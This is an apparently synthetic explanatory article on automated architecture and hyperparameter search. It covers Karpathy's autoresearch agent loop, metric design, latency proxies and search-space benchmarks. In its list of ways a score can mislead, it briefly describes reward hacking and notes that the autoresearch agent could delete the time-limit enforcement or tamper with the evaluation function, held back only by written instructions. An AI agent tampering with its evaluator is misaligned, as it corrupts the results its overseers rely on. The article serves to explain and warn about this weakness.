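# Automated architecture and algorithm search (AutoML): what it optimises, how the metric shapes the result, and where the results transfer

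## What automated architecture and algorithm search is

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, covers methods that choose models, settings or algorithms by search instead of by hand. Theory offers little guidance for most of the many choices in designing a machine-learning system, so designers rely on trial and error. AutoML gives part of this work to a computer. A person still decides what counts as a good result and what the computer may change. The computer then proposes designs, tests them and keeps the ones that score best.

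Most of these designs are neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the structure around the weights: the layers, the operations inside each layer and the connections between them. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network examples, measures its error (the loss) and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this thousands of times. Hyperparameters are settings that must be chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and the batch size (how much data the network processes between adjustments).

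The data are split into three parts. The network learns from the training data, and the designer compares trained networks on separate validation data. The test data are used for neither purpose. They are needed because choosing the best of many networks on the validation data fits the choice to those data. A fair estimate of the chosen network's performance therefore needs a held-out test, on data or tasks that no decision in the search has used.

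Neural architecture search (NAS) looks for a good network structure, and hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) looks for good training settings. In program search, each candidate is a piece of code, which a language model now usually writes or edits. These categories overlap. For example, the number of layers is part of the architecture, but most training scripts list it as a hyperparameter.

### The loop and its formula

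Nearly every method in the field runs some version of one loop. It proposes a candidate, scores it, records the score, and uses the record to decide what to propose next. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the best score. As a formula:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; M\big(w^{*}(a),\, D_{\text{val}}\big)$$

Here $A$ is the search space, the set of all candidates the search can propose, and $a$ is one of them. Training $a$ produces the weights $w^{*}(a)$. The metric $M$ is the number the search maximises. The evaluator (the code and data used to run a candidate and return its metric) computes $M$ on the validation data $D_{\text{val}}$. Where a lower number is better, as with a loss, the search minimises $M$ instead.

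The formula contains a second optimisation inside the first. Finding $w^{*}(a)$ means training the candidate, so each value of $M$ requires a whole training run, which takes minutes for a tiny network and weeks for a large one. The notation is slightly simplified, because training starts from random weights and two runs of the same design end with slightly different weights and scores. If the candidate is a program with nothing to train, such as a sorting routine, the evaluator skips the inner optimisation and runs the program.

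Setting up an automated search involves three design choices. The first is the search space, which can be as small as a handful of settings with a range for each, or as large as anything that fits in a file of code. The second is the search method, the rule that decides which candidate to try next. It may draw candidates at random or favour variations on what has worked so far. The third is how to score candidates. Training every candidate in full often takes too much compute, so many searches use a proxy score, a measurement that needs less compute, such as the loss after a short training run. The choices depend on one another, since a bigger space needs either a better method or scoring that uses less compute.

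### A small loop in detail: autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch*, a small loop in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text). The agent is itself a much larger language model that can edit files and run commands. Karpathy (2026) explains that only three files matter. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation, some constants and the evaluation function, and the agent is instructed not to change it. `train.py` contains the model, the training loop and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights), and the agent may change anything in it. The human edits `program.md`, a page of plain-language instructions.

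In each turn of the loop, the agent looks at the current code and the earlier results and edits `train.py`, for example by halving the batch size from about 524,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) to 262,000. It then starts a training run, which lasts five minutes, excluding start-up time, and the script prints the metric. If the metric has improved, the agent commits the edit to the version history and the next experiment builds on it. If it has got worse, the agent resets the file. If the run crashes, the agent tries a few times to repair the code and abandons the idea if that fails. Its instructions are never to stop and ask a human. The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

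The metric is validation bits per byte. A language model predicts each token of the validation text from the tokens before it, and the more probability it assigns to the tokens that actually occur, the better it predicts. According to a walkthrough of the code, *karpathy/autoresearch*, the metric is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, divided by $\ln 2$ to convert it to bits and then by the length of the text in bytes.

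$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{1}{B \ln 2} \sum_{i} -\ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The $t_i$ are the tokens and $B$ is the number of bytes. A byte has eight bits, so a score of 1 means that the model's predictions could be used to compress the text to an eighth of its raw size. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens avoids penalising a model with a larger vocabulary, which cuts text into longer tokens that are each harder to predict.

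The time limit has a similar purpose. A bigger network learns more from each example but gets through fewer examples in five minutes, so an edit that slows training must improve learning enough to make up for the lost examples. Karpathy notes the drawback that the search finds the best model for one particular machine, and people with different hardware cannot compare their results.

The model has about 50 million parameters, or weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the gains in a single session are modest. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of one session, which shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. The kept changes include the smaller batch, a longer phase of falling learning rate at the end of training, and several adjustments to how far back in the text some layers look. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that the metric improved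 by 2.82% in another session, which lasted 10.5 hours, and that halving the batch size contributed more than any other change.

Karpathy's best-known result comes from a longer run, apparently on nanochat, the larger project that he cut down to make the one-file version. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and training became 11% faster. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the agent had worked on a 12-layer network, the larger model had 24 layers, and the "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is the time an eight-GPU machine needs to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of benchmark tasks.

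gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a retelling of Karpathy's post, lists the problems the agent found: a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse, a group of weights without regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small), an overly narrow attention window, and poorly chosen optimiser settings. Karpathy did not present the changes as novel research, but he was surprised that an agent could find them in code he had already tuned by hand.

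The result is only one author's report about his own project, on two small models. The 11% gain comes from 20 changes applied together, so it does not show which of them still helped at 24 layers. But the agent had been lowering a validation loss, whereas the larger model had to match GPT-2 on benchmark tasks, so the gain held under a different metric as well as at a larger size. This is a small instance of transfer, in which a design keeps its advantage on data, model sizes, hardware or tasks other than those used in the search. Kahn relates that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, also reported a 19% gain from 37 overnight experiments on company data, but outsiders cannot check that figure.

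METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined a similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. METR's cautions also apply to autoresearch. An agent's good ideas may come straight from papers and code in its training data. Public records of such contests omit the failures (Karpathy at least gave the total, which implies about 680 failures). And what speeds up a model of 124 million parameters may not matter for one a thousand times larger. METR's tally also suggests that unglamorous tuning is worthwhile. Over 77 records, training time fell by a factor of 31, and ideas that METR classed as shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21.

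### A short history

The modern field took shape around 2013 with Auto-WEKA, by Chris Thornton, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown. WEKA was a popular collection of machine-learning algorithms, and its users normally picked an algorithm first and then tuned its settings. This can miss the best algorithm, because one that performs poorly with default settings may be the best after tuning. Auto-WEKA treated the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter and searched over algorithms and their settings together.

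In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, pursued the same goal for the structure of neural networks. In their system, a controller network generated the description of another network layer by layer. The system trained that second network on a set of small images, measured its validation accuracy, and used the result as a reward to adjust the controller. The search trained 12,800 networks and used 800 GPUs at once. Few laboratories could afford this, and by 2018 several groups had turned to weight sharing, which trains one large network that contains all the candidates as parts, then scores each candidate with the weights it inherits. These inherited weights replace $w^{*}(a)$ in the formula. This reduces the computation by orders of magnitude, but each score is then only a proxy for the one the candidate would get with $w^{*}(a)$.

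Both lines of work searched spaces that a person had laid out. Program search with language models loosened this restriction. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, a language model wrote new versions of a short program, an evaluator scored them, and the best versions went back into the model's prompt as examples. AlphaEvolve extended the approach to whole files of code in 2025. Autoresearch is also a form of program search with language models.

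Some critics replied to Karpathy that he had merely rediscovered AutoML. He answered, as Kahn reports, that the older architecture search was "in its own category of totally useless by comparison", since his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. He is right that the agent has a larger space to search, because no list of hyperparameters contains every possible edit to a program. But most of the changes it kept in March were to settings that an ordinary hyperparameter search could have covered, and Karpathy conceded that the agent drifts towards such tuning without more specific instructions. He later reported a second round in which the agent, given a pointer to a neighbouring project for inspiration, also added new architectural components that helped. When Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran classical and language-model methods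 on the autoresearch task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, the best classical optimiser did slightly better than the code-editing agents.

### Four ways a high score can mislead

A search returns the candidate with the best score, which may not be the best candidate. This can happen in four ways, all of which are possible in the autoresearch loop.

1. The metric omits something that matters. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text from one collection. It leaves out whether the model can follow an instruction, how much memory it needs and whether a human can still read the code, so the search is free to make any of these worse.

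2. The proxy score ranks candidates wrongly. Five minutes of training favour a design that learns quickly at first. The agent will discard a design that starts slowly, even if it would have overtaken the others after an hour.

3. The best score is partly luck. Scores vary a little from run to run, and a search that keeps the best of many noisy scores tends to keep lucky ones. Selection bias is the part of the winner's score that is luck. In one autoresearch session the agent kept a 5% warm-up, a gradual rise of the learning rate at the start of training; in a later session the same change brought no gain.

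4. The candidate exploits the evaluator. In metric gaming, also known as reward hacking, a candidate scores well through a gap in the evaluator instead of doing the task. The five-minute limit in autoresearch is a constant in the file that the agent must not touch, but the lines that enforce it are in `train.py`, which the agent edits freely. As *karpathy/autoresearch* points out, no technical barrier keeps the agent from deleting those lines or from tampering with the evaluation function. Only the written instructions stand in the way.

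## Choosing the metric

Karpathy claims that his loop applies to "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Checking that a metric is efficient to evaluate is easy, but it is harder to tell whether it captures what its designer cares about. The search cannot help with this, because the metric is its only information about what makes a design good.

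### What searches have optimised

The simplest metric is quality alone, such as the validation accuracy that Zoph and Le's 2016 search maximised. Because that metric doesn't include size or speed, the winning network can be large and slow. Researchers who wanted to run networks on phones and other small devices therefore added measures of resource use. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021), the first such searches, in 2016 and 2017, minimised the number of parameters and arithmetic operations. Others have used latency (the time the finished network needs to answer), energy, memory and chip area. Researchers count operations as FLOPs (floating-point operations) or as multiply-adds, and are often careless about the difference.

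The metric affects which designs a search finds. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on Karpathy's autoresearch code with nine targets in place of the loss. One was the number of parameters. Five measured the resources used in training: tokens, weight updates, operations per token, peak memory and time. Three measured the resources needed to use the trained model: memory per request, and the latency of generating text and of answering a long prompt. When the target was the number of parameters, the agents arrived at a looped network, which applies one stored block of weights eight times instead of storing eight separate blocks. Looping reduces storage but not arithmetic, so a search on loss alone would be unlikely to keep it.

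Chen and colleagues count 32 distinct findings across the nine targets, whereas Karpathy had reported that his loss-driven search found two architectural changes beyond routine tuning. Some of that variety must come from running many more searches, and Chen and colleagues concede that how they group ideas is a matter of interpretation.

Improving one metric may do little for another. One search produced a program with 72% fewer parameters than the starting point, but the training time needed to reach the required quality only fell from 600 seconds to 570. A second search started from that program and minimised training time, which reduced the time to 450 seconds but made the model a quarter larger.

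### Hard constraints

Most people who run a search want several things at once. One solution is to optimise a single number and turn the others into limits that a candidate must meet. Chen and colleagues do this for all nine targets. For the number of parameters $N$ of a program $p$, the problem is:

$$\min_{p} N(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{BPB}(p) < 1.05,\;\; \text{FLOPs}(p) \le 239.1\text{M per token},\;\; \text{memory}(p) \le 44.0\text{ GiB}$$

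BPB is validation bits per byte. The compute and memory limits match what the starting program uses. The quality limit is slightly above that program's loss, to leave room for structural changes.

Hard constraints suit limits that come from outside, such as a chip's memory or a deadline for each video frame. A candidate that misses the deadline is useless however accurate it is, and one that beats it by half gains nothing. But a search will use whatever slack the limit allows. Chen and colleagues repeated the parameter search with three limits on loss, using a simple method that changes one program step by step. With a limit of 1.02 bits per byte, the winner had 26.5 million parameters and a loss of 1.0195. With a limit of 1.05, it had 18.9 million and a loss of 1.0497, and with a limit of 2.0, it had 0.69 million and a loss of 1.9963. A good file-compression program achieves roughly two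 bits per byte on English text, so the smallest model barely works as a language model. The limit therefore determines the quality of the result, and should be a value that would be acceptable in the finished product.

### Weighted formulas and the MnasNet reward

If some loss on one goal is acceptable in exchange for a gain on another, a formula can state the rate of exchange. The best-known example comes from *MnasNet* (2018), in which a Google team searched for image classifiers to run on phones. The reward for a model $m$ is:

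$$R(m) = \text{ACC}(m) \times \left[\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{w}$$

ACC is accuracy, LAT is the latency measured on a real phone, and $T$ is the target latency. The exponent $w$ can take one value for models within the target and another for models over it, but the team used −0.07 for both. They had observed that doubling the latency usually raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, and they wanted a model with twice the latency and 5% higher accuracy to get the same reward as the original. This requires $1.05 \times 2^{w} = 1$, so $w = -\ln 1.05 / \ln 2 \approx -0.07$.

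Suppose the target is 80 ms. A model with 75.0% accuracy at 80 ms scores $75.0 \times 1 = 75.0$. A model with 76.5% accuracy at 120 ms scores $76.5 \times 1.5^{-0.07} \approx 74.4$, and would need about 77.2% accuracy to match the faster model's score. The team also tried a nearly hard constraint, with an exponent of 0 within the target and −1 beyond it. Under that rule, the slower model would score only 51.0.

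Applying the formula with the team's own target of 75 ms to the final accuracies in the paper gives these rewards:

| Model | Accuracy | Latency | Multiply-adds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 (hand-designed) | 70.6% | 113 ms | 575M | 68.6 |
| NASNet-A (searched for accuracy) | 74.0% | 183 ms | 564M | 69.5 |
| MobileNetV2 (hand-designed) | 72.0% | 75 ms | 300M | 72.0 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2% | 78 ms | 312M | 75.0 |
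| MnasNet-A2 | 75.6% | 84 ms | 340M | 75.0 |
| MnasNet-A3 | 76.7% | 103 ms | 403M | 75.0 |

The three MnasNet models come from one search, and their rewards are equal to one decimal place. The exponent therefore works as the team intended, giving a fast model about the same reward as a slower, more accurate one. The team also separated the effect of the reward from that of the new search space by keeping NASNet's search space and changing only the reward. Latency fell from 183 to 100 ms, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.0%.

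The value −0.07 reflects how accuracy and latency traded off for phone-sized image classifiers in 2018, and there is no reason to expect it to suit other settings. The formula also gives odd results when accuracy is close to 100%. If one model is 96% accurate, a model with twice the latency would need 100.8% accuracy to earn the same reward, so the search would never prefer the slower model, even if it made no errors. A formula based on the error rate would suit that case better. Products of scores are also common elsewhere. For example, some alignment searches combine a capability check with the geometric mean, which is a product with equal exponents.

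### Pareto fronts

Often nobody can say in advance how much of one goal to give up for another. The search can then return a set of designs and let a person choose. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of designs that no other design dominates. In the table, MnasNet-A1 dominates NASNet-A because it is faster and more accurate. None of the three MnasNet models dominates another.

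Running a search with several weights in a weighted formula can recover part of the Pareto front, but it can miss designs that someone would want. For example, suppose three models reach 70% accuracy at 40 ms, 72% at 80 ms and 76% at 160 ms, so that none dominates another. Under a MnasNet-style reward, the middle model beats the fast one only if the latency exponent is above −0.041, and beats the slow one only if it is below −0.078. No exponent satisfies both conditions, so the middle model never scores highest, although it is the best choice for anyone with a limit of 100 ms. A method that records every undominated candidate would keep it.

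Pareto fronts suit a search that has to serve several devices, or a decision that involves values as well as engineering. They take more compute to find, because the search must cover the whole front. They are also less useful when there are many goals, because with eight or ten, almost every candidate is best at some combination of them.

### Why operation counts are a poor stand-in for latency

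An operation count can be calculated from the design in almost no time, without a device. Latency has to be measured, and the 2021 survey notes that averaging hundreds of runs for a precise figure slows a search considerably. The count is easier to obtain, but a lower count does not always mean lower latency. In the table above, NASNet-A needs slightly fewer operations than MobileNetV1 but takes 62% longer on the same phone.

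The operation count leaves out most of the other work a device does, such as moving data to and from memory or waiting for one branch of the network before joining it to another. *Latency-Aware Differentiable Neural Architecture Search* (2020) points out that the count also doesn't depend on how the operations are connected. In its experiments, optimising for latency produced faster networks than optimising for operation count, even when the counts were comparable. *MONAS* (2024), a search for microcontrollers (the small chips inside appliances and sensors), found that latency was not proportional to the count because the chip's software library implements some operations more efficiently than others.

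How closely operation count tracks latency depends on the network. In *SVD-NAS* (2022), which compresses existing networks, 59% fewer operations made ResNet-18 45% faster on a phone. For EfficientNet-B0, 23% fewer operations cut latency by only 1.9%, because that network uses operations that run inefficiently on phone processors. The paper still concludes that operation count is a usable proxy for latency, especially for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. Its figures for MobileNetV2, 12.5% fewer operations and 1.0% less latency, hardly support that.

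Chen and colleagues report two searches on language models. The first aimed to reduce training operations and cut them by 72%, but the time to generate text, measured without a cache, fell only from 552 to 520 ms. The second started from the resulting program and aimed to reduce latency. It cut generation time to 65 ms and left the operation count unchanged.

Operation counts predict latency better when all the candidates use the same few building blocks. On one microcontroller, *MicroNAS* (2023) found that they explained about 97% of the variation in latency, but the average error was still 15.6 ms, which is too much for a tight deadline. The paper's alternative is to time each possible operation once on the chip, store the times in a lookup table, and add them up for each candidate. This reduced the error to 1.6 ms and needs no further measurement during the search.

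A latency lookup table is valid only for the device that produced it. In *Hardware Aware Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search using Representation Similarity Metric* (2023), networks found under one operation limit ran faster on a Pixel 3 phone than networks found under less than half that limit ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer. The difference is mostly due to the phone being faster, but it shows that an operation count alone can't be converted to milliseconds.

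### The budget as part of the metric

Autoresearch's five-minute limit is in effect part of its metric, since it favours designs that learn fast on one particular GPU. Chen and colleagues tested how far this effect goes by taking six winning programs from searches that trained each candidate for ten minutes, and retraining them, along with the starting program, for an hour. After half an hour the winners were well ahead. The best program for saving tokens had reached a loss that the starting program needed almost 48 minutes to match. After an hour, all six were behind, at between 0.9365 and 0.9765 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program. Part of the reason is that two of the programs Chen and colleagues examined had learning-rate schedules suited to ten-minute runs. The rate had fallen to zero or nearly zero before the half-hour mark, so the networks had almost stopped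 learning.

Memory limits work the same way. In their comparison on autoresearch, Ferreira and colleagues capped training memory at 80 GB and recorded a loss of 100 for any run that exceeded the cap, where a normal loss is about 1. With settings drawn at random, 56% of runs ran out of memory, so their scores reflected the memory cap rather than the quality of the model.

A search can limit network size by accident. *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (2026) runs the language model that designs the networks on the same 24 GB card that trains them. Gu, Ignatov and Timofte note that this implicitly favours compact networks, which they regard as an advantage for small devices. A larger language model also leaves less memory for training the networks it designs.

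*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives each candidate 30% of its planned training, with limits of one hour of GPU time and 11 GB of memory, the capacity of the GPUs used. The system then trains the eight best candidates in full and chooses among them again. This corrects mistakes in the ranking of those eight but doesn't help a design that was excluded because it needed 12 GB.

The hardware may even affect which ideas agents try. adlrocha describes a night when 35 agents ran autoresearch-style experiments on a network of volunteers' machines. The agents on laptops without a GPU concentrated on how to initialise and normalise the weights, since they lacked the compute for larger changes. This account comes from the project's founder, and nobody appears to have checked it.

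### What happens to qualities left out

A quality that the metric omits can still improve if it correlates with the score, but in face recognition that correlation can be weak. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 architectures in 355 runs on two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. The networks had to match a photograph to another of the same person. A photograph's rank is the number of pictures of other people that the network places closer to it than the right match, so 0 is perfect. Rank disparity is the gap between the average rank for men and the average rank for women.

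Among the reasonably accurate face recognition networks, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so choosing an architecture for its accuracy does little to ensure that it is fair. The usual practice had been to pick the most accurate architecture and then try to reduce its bias.

Dooley and colleagues instead searched for both goals together, over 729 variants of a network block as well as the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. They used ParEGO, which combines the goals into one number and varies their weights during the search to explore different parts of the front. On CelebA, one of the resulting networks had an error of 3.22% and a disparity of 1.96, compared with 11.30% and 4.6 for ArcFace, a standard system. However, the paper's text also gives ArcFace's error as 4.35%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On VGGFace2,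 the searched network had a lower disparity than the best hand-designed one (0.23 against 0.27) but a higher error (3.66% against 3.56%). Neither dominates the other, so the abstract's claim that the searched models dominate all strong rivals on both collections is too strong.

The lowest disparity in the paper, 0.03, is suspect. It comes from one searched network after an extra treatment that flips some of the training labels. The same treatment raised the two sibling networks' errors above 12% and their disparities to 4.5 or more.

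The choice of fairness measure also matters, because a network that often fails for everyone can look fair on a ratio of error rates. A network from a rival search method scored better than the authors' on the ratio between men and women, but its accuracy was 86.8% against their 96.3%. The authors report that their networks also did better across race and age groups, which the search had not measured, but they warn that lower disparity does not settle whether anyone should use face recognition for a given purpose. Dooley and Richeek Das extended the approach to tabular data in 2023.

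With image generators the difficulty is that nobody has a good measure of the main goal. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other: a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Searches for better designs rely mainly on two scores, and both depend on Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. The Inception Score is high when Inception labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across images. It involves no real images at all. A generator that produced one clear picture for each label, and repeated those pictures forever, would get the highest possible score. The Fréchet Inception Distance does use real images. It compares the mean and covariance of Inception's internal features for the two sets:

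$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of Inception's features for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images, and a lower score is better. The score penalises much of the repetition, but it does not penalise flaws that leave the mean and covariance unchanged, including any that Inception's features do not capture.

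These weaknesses matter more in a search than in a comparison of a few hand-made designs. Picking the best-scoring design from thousands favours those whose faults the score misses, even if none was designed to exploit the evaluator. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2025), in *Neural Architecture Search for Generative Adversarial Networks*, review this work and call for more robust metrics and more varied data. Earlier reviews had compared the methods mostly on two datasets of small images.

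### Questions to ask before a search starts

1. What would a useless candidate with an excellent score look like? If someone can describe one in a minute, the metric needs another term or another limit.

2. Does the formula agree with decisions people have already made? Taking a few pairs of existing designs where the preference is clear and computing their scores costs almost nothing, and it exposes a bad exponent before the search spends any compute on it.

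3. Where will the finished design run? The MnasNet team timed one image at a time on a single phone core. The latency-aware search of 2020 timed batches of 32 on a data-centre GPU. A network that is fast in one of these settings may be slow in the other.

4. How fine is the measurement? Chen and colleagues checked training progress every 30 seconds, and four of their seven search systems tied at exactly 270 seconds. A search cannot rank candidates that differ by less than one step of the scale.

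5. What score does a crash receive? Ferreira and colleagues chose a large finite penalty so that the search methods could learn which settings to avoid. Gu and colleagues passed the error message back to the language model. If crashes are free, a search may waste much of its time on designs that cannot run.

6. What will someone check at the end that the search never used? For a face-recognition network this could be the error for a group that the metric ignored, and for a small language model an hour of training instead of five minutes. It is best to choose the check in advance, because after a long search there is a strong temptation to pick one that the winner passes.

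## Defining the search space

A search can only return a design that its search space contains, however good the metric is. For ordinary tuning, defining the space takes a few minutes. Architectures are harder because the options depend on one another. For example, a filter size for the ninth layer is only relevant if the network has at least nine layers.

### The main kinds of space

The simplest search space is a list of settings. A candidate has one value for each setting, so the number of candidates is the product of the number of options for each setting. White, Safari and colleagues point out in their 2023 survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, that the range of one setting in such a list usually doesn't depend on the value of another.

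A whole-network space describes the complete network at once. In the most flexible version, the search chooses every operation and connection, up to a maximum depth. Other versions start from a standard network and vary its dimensions, such as the number of layers in a GPT-style language model, their width and the number of attention heads in each. White and colleagues concede that searching a space with fixed connections is, strictly speaking, hyperparameter tuning.

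Cell spaces are based on the observation that successful hand-designed image networks often repeat one block many times. The search designs only this block, called a cell, and a person fixes the outer skeleton that holds the copies. The NASNet space contains about $10^{35}$ candidates, and the popular space introduced with the DARTS search method contains about $10^{18}$. Hierarchical spaces let the search change both the cell and the skeleton.

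A grammar is a set of rules for building networks out of smaller parts. One rule might define a block as a single operation, two blocks in a row, or two blocks side by side whose outputs are added. Applying the rules repeatedly produces networks of very different shapes and sizes. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* observes that using a grammar moves the manual work from designing architectures to designing grammars.

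The widest search space is free-form code, as in autoresearch, where *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) describes the space itself as mutable. The hardware, the time limit and the language model's tendencies still restrict what the search tries.

### Counting a small space

Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a cell space small enough to train in full. Its cell has four nodes, which hold intermediate results, and every node receives a connection from each earlier one. That makes $0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ connections. Each connection carries one of five operations: block the signal, pass it on unchanged, average each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, or apply a convolution (a small learned filter that slides across the image) of size 1-by-1 or 3-by-3. The number of candidates is therefore:

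$$5^{6} = 15{,}625$$

A fifth node would bring the connections to ten and the candidates to almost ten million. In 341 of the 15,625 candidates, the blocked connections leave no path from the cell's input to its output, so the network cannot do better than guessing.

All candidates otherwise share the same skeleton, which has 15 copies of the cell in three groups, and the same training recipe. Dong and Yang chose four nodes so that the space would include something like the residual block, which was already known to work well as the building block of ResNet, a very successful hand-designed network.

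### Tabular benchmarks

Dong and Yang trained every candidate on three sets of small images and published the results. This makes NAS-Bench-201 a tabular benchmark, in which a search method looks up a candidate's accuracy in a table instead of training the candidate. A search that would have taken days of GPU time takes a fraction of a second, so researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. They can also measure how far the candidate a search selects falls short of the best one in the space. The table saves less time for weight-sharing methods, which still have to train their shared network. The benchmark is still in use, for example as the main test in *ZAPS* (2026).

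These are Dong and Yang's results on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. The averages and spreads for each search method come from 500 runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70% | 0.36 |
| Evolution | 93.92% | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.85% | 0.37 |
| BOHB (a hyperparameter optimiser) | 93.61% | 0.52 |
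| ResNet (hand-designed, no search) | 93.97% | – |
| Best candidate in the space | 94.37% | – |

Random search comes within 0.67 percentage points of the best candidate, so no other method can beat it by more than that. Averaged over 500 runs, evolution beats random search by only 0.22 points, which is less than the typical variation between two runs of the same method. A paper that ran each method once could therefore rank them in almost any order. ResNet, which was designed by hand, beats all four averages.

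Accuracies are close together only among the best cells. A cell that passes the signal on unchanged along all six connections reaches 54.30%, and the DARTS method ended up with that cell. Dong and Yang suspect the cause was that DARTS used settings chosen for a different search space. The benchmark can therefore identify a method that fails badly, but it hardly distinguishes between methods that work. *Transferable knowledge graphs with executable learned operators for algorithm design* (Chacón Sartori, García and colleagues, 2026) also describes the benchmark's accuracy range as compressed. It reports that only about four of the ten best candidates on CIFAR-10 stayed in the top ten when training started from different random weights.

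The much larger DARTS space has the same problem. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 214 networks drawn from it at random, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. They then replaced the operations with a deliberately inferior set, which shifted the accuracies by only 0.18 points. Most of the networks' quality apparently came from the human-designed structure around the operations. *Rethink DARTS Search Space and Renovate a New Benchmark* (2023) reports that the three best methods beat random sampling by 1.3% in a larger and harder variant of the space, whereas earlier studies found gaps below 0.5% in the original. A small difference between two methods may therefore reflect the space more than the methods.

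A table of precomputed results also fixes the training recipe, so a candidate that needs a different learning rate gets a poor score that no search method can correct. Because the best cell is public, a researcher can tune a method towards it, even unintentionally. Dong and Yang ask users not to add rules that favour particular operations.

### The trade-off between narrow and wide spaces

In a narrow search space, nearly every candidate is decent because someone has already removed most of the bad ones. *BBOWP-Bench* (2026) measured this effect in spaces defined by language models. It sampled 100,000 random points from the standard space for an optimisation problem and from the models' versions. In one example, scores were mostly higher in GPT-5 mini's space than in the standard one. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed the number of trees in a model at a single value, which left one fewer setting to search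 but made it impossible to find the best number of trees if it was a different value.

A wide space has the opposite problem, because few of the networks it allows are any good. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* compares random search in a narrow, purpose-built space with random search in einspace, a wide space from 2024 that is defined by a grammar. On CIFARTile, a four-class image task, random search reached an error of 11.28% with 160 candidates from the narrow space and 69.10% with 1,000 candidates from einspace. Guessing would give 75%. The comparison somewhat favours the narrow space, because its training settings had already been tuned to the task.

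When the search space allows free-form code, some candidates don't run. In *GraphIR*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe two common failures when a language model edits a network's code: one layer's output no longer fits the next layer's input, or the edit rearranges the code without changing the architecture. They also wrote 120 questions about which parts of a network depend on which. A model that saw only the code correctly answered one in six of those about interfaces and failures.

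Even when candidates can be any code, language models tend to propose a narrow set of patterns familiar from their training data, according to *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026). The paper's method extracts working modules from existing code and has an algorithm rearrange them, while the language model fills in details. In *Structuring Open-Ended NAS*, Sakuma, Yoshimura and colleagues (2026) have a person write a template of architectural attributes, which a language model then fills with ideas from published papers. Both methods restrict the search somewhat to get more usable candidates.

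Widening the space can still help a stalled search. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let one agent run about 100 experiments on an image network over ten weeks. Its progress stalled for dozens of experiments and resumed after they gave it access to the research literature and allowed changes to the code. Since they made both changes together, in a single run, nobody can tell which one mattered. Later they gave the agent five directions as examples, and it tried versions of all five. So even an agent that can write any code may search mainly in the directions people suggest.

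### AgentNAS: a language model draws the space

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (July 2026) presents AgentNAS, in which a language model defines the search space and a conventional method searches it. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments, first writes complete networks and their training settings. It receives each batch's scores before writing the next, and the best network becomes the seed.

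The model then turns the seed into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. The scaffold keeps most of the seed's large-scale structure, such as its depth. Some slots sit between modules and do nothing unless the search fills them, and one extra slot rescales the learning rate. Twenty slots with eight options each give $8^{20} \approx 10^{18}$ combinations, about as many as the DARTS space. A preliminary version with a slot for every operation had about $10^{90}$ combinations. Finally, an evolutionary search recombines the modules.

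The budget is at most 160 candidates for designing the seed and 160 for searching the slots. The einspace results used for comparison took 500 to 1,000 candidates. The 17 tasks include image classification, audio tagging, and predicting the result of a chess game from a position. For seven of them, the model could inspect the data but did not know what the task was.

AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of the 17 tasks, but the seed alone did so on ten. The slot search added only one, a heart-signal problem where the seed had narrowly trailed a network designed by experts. It reduced the error on 15 of the 17 tasks, though sometimes by very little.

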